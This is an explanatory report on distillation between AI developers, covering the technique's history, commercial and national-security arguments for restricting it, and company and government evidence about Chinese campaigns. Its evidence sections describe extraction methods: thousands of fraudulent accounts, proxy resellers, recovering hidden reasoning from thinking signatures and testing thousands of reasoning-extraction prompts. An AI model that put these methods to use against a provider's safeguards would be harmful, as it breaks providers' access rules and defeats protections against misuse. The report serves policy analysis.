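# Commercial and national-security arguments for restricting capability transfer between AI developers

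## What is capability transfer, and what are the arguments for restricting it?

Capability transfer is any process by which one AI developer's model gains abilities that another developer's model already has. The kind now in dispute is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a developer might ask a competitor's model to find and fix a bug in accounting software and get back working code with an explanation. The developer saves the task and the answer, collects many more such pairs, and trains its own model to produce similar answers.

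A single request of this kind looks like any other customer's. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gives the typical example of a prompt that tells the model it is an expert data analyst and asks for complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

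Leading US AI companies and the US government want to restrict distillation done without the permission of the teacher model's owner. Their commercial argument is that competitors get capabilities without paying for the research behind them. Their security argument is that copied capabilities lose their safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm) and strengthen rival states. Both arguments entered US policy in 2026. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of extracting capabilities from US models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale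 Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

### How a model gets its abilities

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, mostly keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model and receive text in response.

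*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how training sets those numbers in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. Post-training refines the result through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates high-quality example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts difficult problems and receives a reward when it solves them.

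A competitor's model can help at each of these points. Its answers can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it can filter errors and junk out of pre-training text. It can also write problems for reinforcement learning and grade the student model's attempts. Grading matters most where success is hard to check. A simple program can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but CNAS notes that it takes a very capable model to judge whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact. Distillers also value the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer, because a student can learn the method from it as well as the result. Many providers hide these traces for that reason.

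### From model compression to copying

Distillation started as a way to make a developer's own systems cheaper to run. Researchers often got their best results by training many models and averaging their predictions, but the combined system was too slow and expensive to offer to many users. In 2006, Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that a single small model could be trained to approximate the combined predictions, a technique they called "model compression". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea at Google and named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

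Their method makes use of the teacher's wrong answers. A model that sorts pictures assigns a probability to every possible label, and even the tiny probabilities carry information. A picture of a BMW has very little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance than of passing for a carrot. A student that sees only the correct label learns nothing of this, while a student that sees the teacher's whole spread of probabilities (the "soft targets") picks up how the teacher generalises. Good teachers are usually almost certain, so Hinton and colleagues first flattened the spread. A model computes a raw score zᵢ for each label i and turns the scores into probabilities qᵢ by the formula

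qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose a handwritten 2 scores 10 as a "2", 4 as a "3" and 1 as a "7". At T = 1 the probabilities come out at 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%, and the likeness to a 3 barely registers in training. At T = 5 they are 68%, 21% and 11%.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network gave to each possible digit. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they adjusted a single number in that network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

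Under this strict definition, a developer with only API access cannot distil a closed model, because the method requires access to the teacher model's internals. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* makes this point and adds that a student model can still learn quite a bit from the teacher's answers alone. The term "distillation" now covers that case too. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year as the Google paper, already used it for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described the current practice as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another.

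The wider meaning of distillation has no clear boundary. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a developer that uses a GPT model to make data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs the tool over many documents and trains a new model from scratch on the output. Lambert asks whether that final model is distilled from GPT but leaves the question open, and anyone who drafts a rule against distillation will have to answer it.

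Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Toner told the senators that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and Anthropic calls the practice routine among frontier developers. Developers also learn from each other's models. According to Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

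### Other channels, and why distillation gets the attention

Theft of weights would be the most complete form of transfer. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes. A thief who copied it would have all of the model's capabilities and could modify it, without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of its own training, but it cannot copy the whole model.

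Know-how is much easier to move than weights. A valuable training method may fit into a sentence or two, and researchers still remember it when they change employers. Intruders also steal know-how. In 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole details of how the company develops its technology. Training data can leak as well. In 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies datasets to leading US developers.

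Capabilities also spread when developers choose to publish their methods or, in some cases, release their weights. These releases can pass on what a developer has learned from someone else. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in a US journal of law and security policy, cites an analysis in which a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from US models and others then acquire them from the first group's papers and open weights. The later recipients never need to contact the US provider.

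Distillation draws most of the attention partly because ordinary security does little to prevent it. US companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights, but a distiller needs only a model's answers, which these companies sell. Its legal status is also unsettled. Stealing weights is clearly a crime and reading a published paper clearly isn't, but distilling a competitor's model often breaches the provider's terms without being illegal in itself. Another reason for the attention is distillation's connection to US export controls on advanced chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in November that Chinese entities were using the output of American models in part to offset those controls.

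Distillation is not necessarily the most important channel. Toner thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers follow so closely behind US ones. Five months later, however, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

### The commercial argument

OpenAI gave the commercial complaint its usual wording in a February 2026 memo to a House committee. It accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and its US competitors had built, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. To free-ride is to benefit from another's spending without sharing its cost. Spelled out, the argument runs:

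1. A model's outputs carry its capability, so a student that trains on them gains much of what the teacher can do.
2. Copying in this way costs far less than the research that produced the capability.
3. Copies take customers from the innovator or force its prices down, and so cut its returns.
4. Developers that expect lower returns pay for less frontier research.
5. Restricting unauthorised distillation would prevent this at an acceptable cost.

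Anthropic writes that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that US laboratories invest billions in computing power for training and try to earn it back through subscriptions and API fees, which works only while the capabilities stay proprietary. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that distillation could also weaken the incentive to invest. It cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

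Each premise needs its own evidence, because a student model might match its teacher on every test without taking any customers from the teacher's developer, while a fairly poor copy might still do commercial damage. Defense One (2026) reported that Kratsios conceded in his April memo that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to ASIS International, he also warned in the memo that they can appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That appearance may be enough to hurt sales if buyers go by benchmark scores and price.

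The best-known reply is about the harm restriction would do. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that frontier developers themselves drew on open-source software, published research and the writing of humanity at large. On this view, broad new rights to stop others from learning from a model's behaviour would concentrate AI in even fewer hands, and someone could oppose them for that reason while accepting that distillers free-ride.

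### The security argument

The security argument is shorter:

1. Copied models lack the safeguards of the models they learned from.
2. The copies reach hostile users or hostile states.
3. Those users or states would not otherwise have had the capability as soon.
4. Restricting unauthorised distillation would delay them.

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. Foreign laboratories could then feed the unprotected capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and if they released the weights, no government could control the spread. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gives a similar warning in *Adversarial Distillation*. Kratsios, quoted by ASIS International, went further and wrote that distillation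 campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Distillation is to blame if safeguards fail to pass from teacher to student by default, but a developer that removes them on purpose could do the same to a model it had built unaided.

The claim about timing is hard to test because it compares the actual world with one in which nobody copied. Sokhansanj wants government researchers to find out whether open-weight models that are already available could give a dangerous user the same help. Restriction would gain little if they could. Otherwise, even a few months of extra lead time (the interval between a developer's release of a capability and a competitor's matching it) might be worthwhile, because defenders could use that time to prepare.

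Advocates often present the two arguments together, but they apply to different conduct. If a US start-up copies Claude without permission and adds excellent safeguards, it has free-ridden, but there is little security reason to object. The danger would be greater if a laboratory with ties to a hostile military bought a licence to distil, even though a provider happy with the price would have no commercial grievance. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) describes attempts by private companies "all over the world" to extract its models' capabilities, and a complaint against most of these companies would have to be commercial. The sanctions proposal in Just Security is based expressly on national security and does not claim that US laboratories are commercially innocent.

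### "Attack", "theft" and "unauthorised distillation"

The usual terms for capability transfer imply that it is wrong. Anthropic writes of "distillation attacks", and a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 has "AI Model Theft" in its title. MeriTalk reported that Kratsios announced on X that foreign entities were running campaigns "to steal American AI". IAPS calls the practice "IP theft at scale", and Google calls it a type of corporate espionage.

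Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term in Interconnects, because the stigma will attach to all distillation, including the work of academics and small companies that depend on it. He objects to the reported campaigns' use of false identities and of prompts that trick a model into revealing what its developer meant to hide, which he would call "jailbreaking or abuse". Sokhansanj disputes "theft" because a distiller takes no weights or code and receives the kind of answer that any legitimate user could get. If every breach of a provider's terms were theft, the word would have no limit. Other critics find the accusation hypocritical because the companies making it trained their own models on scraped web pages. Defenders of the strong words can answer that the campaigns Anthropic reported used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which is considerably worse than ignoring the terms of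 service. "Attack" describes the evasion reasonably well but the training poorly.

"Adversarial distillation" has no fixed meaning. CNAS's definition requires a foreign adversary, but the Frontier Model Forum's does not, so a US company that secretly copied another US company's model would meet only the Forum's definition.

"Unauthorised distillation" means distillation against the provider's terms or access rules. Kratsios used nearly the same phrase in his memo. Critics of the word "theft" can accept it too, since it means only that a developer trained on another's outputs when the provider had forbidden this. It leaves open whether the provider was entitled to forbid it. The term covers conduct that varies widely in seriousness, from a start-up that ignores a rarely enforced clause to a laboratory that hides behind thousands of false accounts.

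## What is the evidence that developers copy one another's models?

The evidence that AI developers train on competitors' outputs is strong, and most of it comes from the companies that own the teacher models. Those companies can see which accounts send requests, where the traffic comes from, how customers pay and what they ask for. They usually can't see how the answers are used. A provider can therefore show that a competitor collected millions of answers, but it has to infer that the competitor trained a model on them and that the training made the model better.

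### OpenAI and Google

Shortly after DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. OpenAI gave more detail in its memo of 12 February 2026 to the House committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI alleged in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written software to query American models automatically and collect the answers as training material. OpenAI also said it had seen accounts associated with those employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from.

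These are specific allegations about the staff of a named company, but in the passages Reuters quoted, OpenAI did not say how many accounts or requests were involved or how it had linked the accounts to DeepSeek. OpenAI also had a motive to make them, since it competes with DeepSeek and was writing to lawmakers who could restrict its competitor. In testimony to the same committee, Mahmood gives the letter's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which sounds more like a policy argument than an incident report.

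On the same day, Google published its own findings on "model extraction attacks" against its Gemini models. Its main example was a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, according to IT Brief New Zealand, so this is evidence of an attempt that, on Google's account, largely failed. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's publication as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero.

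Google attributed the distillation attempts in its report to "researchers and private sector companies globally", but others have since used the report as evidence against China in particular. Mahmood told Congress that all the major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. Uren (2026) wrote much the same in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

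### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published far more detail eleven days later. It reported that three Chinese developers had used the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned above to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and the model's response). MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, generated over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, generated just over 150,000, about 1% of the total.

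Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, the metadata attached to each request and clues from the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

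The prompts also suggest copying. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. They also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which produces the scores a developer needs for reinforcement learning. A company that only wanted help with daily work would have little reason to send such requests at this scale.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. According to Uren, the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) counted over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, the largest campaign Anthropic had measured. It also covered six other Chinese developers.

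| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
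| Xiaomi (MiMo) | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added. They are also a little hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell in May and early June, another 122 million would have had to arrive in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million a day. Either Alibaba sped up sharply after the first count ended or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

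All these counts measure traffic, and not all of the traffic produced training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges, so others may never have reached a training set. Alibaba used Claude partly as an engineering assistant, to help build its internal systems for developing models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

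It is also difficult to tell who sent a given request. One of the two pools of accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Chinese developers mostly reach Claude through proxy resellers, which hide the real user and have many other customers. Uren lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among these customers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a student who wants help with an essay breaks its rules just as a developer distilling the model does. A large volume of unauthorised Chinese traffic is therefore weak evidence of distillation by itself.

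However, the counts may miss a good deal of copying. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. A developer that does this never has to contact the provider. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on it. Anthropic thinks MiniMax did this to harvest the conversations, which seems likely, although the service could also have earned money.

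The methods are better evidence than the totals. Claude's API withholds the model's raw reasoning and returns a reference to it, which Anthropic calls a thinking signature. If the conversation continues, the API uses the signature to look up the reasoning. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new conversations and got Claude to convert them back into the full reasoning text. DeepSeek used the same method. Another developer, which Anthropic does not name, tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Ordinary uses of Claude, such as fixing bugs, don't require any of these methods. Together with the attribution to particular companies, the methods make a strong case that these developers were collecting training data on purpose.

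Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider wouldn't normally know this, but it might in some cases, because several of the developers also used Claude to work on their training systems. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not explain how it reached its conclusion about Qwen.

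Anthropic has an obvious interest in these claims, because it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. It used the February disclosure to argue for those controls, saying that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement makes it harder for Anthropic to complain about fairness, but it has little bearing on whether the company's traffic records are accurate. The bigger problem is that those records are private and no outsider has checked them.

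### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies' accusations, writing that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Anthropic had already accused all of these companies except StepFun. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, which weakens the agencies' statement as independent confirmation. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they may also be repeating some of Anthropic's evidence.

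Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

Later versions of the two models explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year. According to FDD, some developers claimed that the updated R1 had learned from Gemini, which would match the agencies' list. A late version of V3 could also have learned from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after the updated R1, and too late for a period that ended in mid-2025. The agencies must have got some of the dates or models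 wrong.

The list of Moonshot's teachers has problems too. It includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an odd entry in a list of unauthorised distillation because it is one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These problems suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, but they don't mean that the campaigns didn't happen. I would put less weight on any single entry than on the general finding.

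The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much effort a company made and little about how much it gained. With resellers charging a fraction of the official price, a developer might send a great many queries for a modest improvement. The US government also has a stake in the answer. It has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese developers' progress is less embarrassing for the government if they caught up by copying.

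### Was Kimi K3 distilled from Claude Fable 5?

The most disputed accusation concerns Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot claimed that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). Shares in SoftBank, which investors often treat as a proxy for OpenAI, fell by 9% the day after the announcement.

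Six days after the launch, Kratsios gave the White House's explanation in a post on X, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between access methods to avoid detection. The Treasury secretary and the US trade representative made similar claims, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. Several researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

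One objection is that Moonshot had very little time to copy Fable 5. Accounts of how long it had differ because the model was not continuously available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released the model on 9 June, suspended it for all users on 12 June when the US government placed it under export controls, and restored access on 1 July. K3 launched 37 days after the first release and 15 days after access returned. The public could use Fable 5 for about 18 days before then.

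Eighteen days is too short for Fable to have shaped most of K3. Pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes many weeks, and Moonshot must have chosen K3's design and begun training it well before 9 June. It could still have used Fable's answers in the last stages of post-training, since other developers have collected data quickly enough for that. In ten days, Zhipu put 770,609 exchanges through its pipeline for cleaning Claude's reasoning traces, and MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model. The timing is therefore evidence against the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but not against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some Fable data.

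Anthropic's own report is a more serious problem for the White House. Anthropic can see Fable's traffic and would have good reason to publicise an attack on its best model. In September it wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. The only attempt on Fable that it described was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of its safeguards. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went to Anthropic's Opus models, which rank below Fable. In the same month, however, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

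Both accounts could be true. The government may have learned something from inside Moonshot, or Moonshot may have bought conversations with Fable from a reseller, in which case Anthropic would have seen only the reseller's customers. Anthropic may also have chosen not to publish everything it knew. There is good evidence that Moonshot was harvesting Claude's reasoning, mainly from Opus, in the months around K3's launch, but the claim about Fable depends almost entirely on the government's word.

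K3's performance is also inconclusive. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated K3's general ability from a smaller set of tests, adjusting for their difficulty, and placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. On that estimate, K3 was about as capable as US models from early 2026. Moonshot could have reached that level with the help of older teacher models, or through its own research, without access to Fable.

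### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers, who have published accounts of training on American models' outputs. Reuters found several examples in its review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper, co-written by researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan, describes using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents to teach a smaller model to organise such work.

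These papers avoid the weakness of the company reports, because the researchers had no reason to invent evidence against themselves. They also show how a teacher's answers were used to train a student, a step that the provider usually can't see. But they describe fairly small projects, mostly with teachers that were no longer at the frontier, and openly published research is very different from a secret campaign through thousands of false accounts. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

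The documents also describe a milder role for the Chinese government than some US officials do. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, and eight government agencies included support for it in a manufacturing policy in January 2026. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

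### Copying by US developers

US developers learn from competitors' models too. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. This is stronger evidence than most of the accusations against others because he was admitting it about his own company, but his one-word answer leaves open how much xAI took and how much it gained. Mahmood also names xAI among the US companies that have accused Chinese developers of distillation attacks, and the advisory lists two versions of its Grok model among the teacher models.

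Thinking Machines, a US start-up, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began the supervised fine-tuning with data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia describes this as a legal route that the terms for GPT and Claude do not offer. If the accusations against Moonshot are correct, though, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from American models. Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, wants US developers to sell training rights to other Western companies, which would help the kind of start-up it invests in.

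Other companies skip distillation and build directly on a competitor's weights. The US company Cursor acknowledged in March that its Composer 2 coding agent ran on Kimi K2.5, as Gordon reported. The evidence for unauthorised distillation by US companies is much weaker than for Chinese ones, but this may partly reflect who has investigated. Anthropic's disclosures concern Chinese developers, and the agencies' advisory was about China from the start. A US company could also buy access to Claude or GPT directly, without the false accounts and proxy resellers that helped expose the Chinese campaigns.

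### Did the copying make the models good?

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither can compare a Chinese frontier model trained on American outputs with the same model trained without them.

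The traffic figures offer little help. Between May and July, Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, yet scaling01 describes Moonshot's K3 as a noticeable jump over Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and release date, and much of Alibaba's data may have arrived too late for that version of Qwen. Still, if the number of queries largely determined a model's quality, one would expect Qwen to be the better model.

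The speed of Chinese progress is equally ambiguous evidence of copying. Scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores on one popular index had risen faster than those of American developers since some time between August and October 2025, although the Chinese developers had less computing power. Distillation is one possible reason. Another is that catching up is easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown which directions work. Developers can also train specifically for the skills that well-known benchmarks test. Finally, Scaling01 singled out the two fastest-growing Chinese developers for its calculation, which would make Chinese progress look quicker than it was.

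In Anthropic's experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the harvested answers were probably useful. The experiments don't show how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from those answers, which depends on what a student model can learn from a teacher model's outputs.

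## How much of a model's ability can be learned from its outputs?

Small models can learn a great deal from a teacher model's outputs, particularly in maths and coding, and when the outputs include the teacher's reasoning. It is far less certain how much the largest models learn this way. Their developers follow any copying with long runs of reinforcement learning, and no outsider has measured how much of the finished model's ability comes from the copied data.

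### What a teacher can supply

The simplest way to use a teacher model is to have it write and solve problems, which spares the student a long search. The technology blog addxorrol (2026) explains how a model improves once human examples run out. The developer picks a problem the model solves only occasionally, runs the model many times and trains it on the successful attempts. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, collecting a reasonable variety of solutions takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. Once a competitor sells a model that solves such problems reliably, the developer can buy the solutions instead.

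The developer still has to work out which problems are worth solving. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, took coding questions from 27 sources, had the same teacher answer 31,600 from each, and trained a fresh copy of the same student on each set. The best source gave an average score 17 percentage points higher than the worst. Simple questions written by a model often did as well as carefully curated ones, but the researchers had to run the experiments to find out which worked. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding the questions is now often the hardest part, especially if each one needs a software environment for the student to practise in later.

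A student model can score far higher when it is trained on the teacher's reasoning traces as well as its answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that a student with 1.5 billion weights solved 74.9% of the school word problems in GSM8K after training on full traces, and 6.1% after training on the final answers alone. Part of that gap probably comes from the format, because a model that has learned to reply with only a number stops writing out its working and fails on problems it could otherwise have solved.

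The student also has to be good enough to follow the reasoning. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same student reached 44.2% with traces and 10.4% with answers alone. A weaker student with 1 billion weights reached only 8.2% with traces and 6.5% without them. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) similarly argues that a detailed derivation may contain everything the student needs in a form that it struggles to learn from. Providers that hide their models' traces reduce what a distiller gets, but Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that students gained some ability even from the summaries of reasoning that commercial providers show their customers.

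Teachers can also clean or select data that a developer already has. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is of this rather benign kind. A model processes a lot of text to produce a little good training data, and several companies' models could do this. Guha and colleagues raised average scores by 6% over random selection by having GPT-4o-mini pick the hardest coding questions, and by 4% by keeping the maths questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest answers. Neither is a frontier model. Attempts to filter out bad answers brought no clear benefit over training on all the answers.

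The last use is grading, and it needs some explanation of how reinforcement learning works. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes DeepSeek's method. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Training then uses the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

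and makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are wrong, no answer is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that question.

In reinforcement learning, a teacher model can supply the rewards when no simple program can check the answers, but the student must generate the attempts because the training is meant to correct its own tendencies. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts uses most of the compute. Epoch AI estimated that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, based on roughly 8,000 training steps × 1,024 questions per step × 64 answers per question × 4,000 tokens per answer. The numbers of questions and answers are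 assumptions based on DeepSeek's earlier work, so the true total could easily be half that.

### From imitating style to learning to reason

Early experiments suggested that training on another model's outputs transferred style much more readily than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated roughly 70% of the trained models' answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

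On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students did no better than before their training, and sometimes did worse. More training data mainly made them sound more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a LLaMA model without this training also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student with the most training. One student's explanation of a machine-learning technique was confident and well organised but completely wrong.

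Imitation worked much better in the same study when the training data focused on one task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts about people, places and events. Training on these raised the 13-billion-weight student's score on that test from 20% to 27%, nearly two-thirds of the way to ChatGPT's 31%. Training the same student on the broad set of conversations had lowered its score to 15%.

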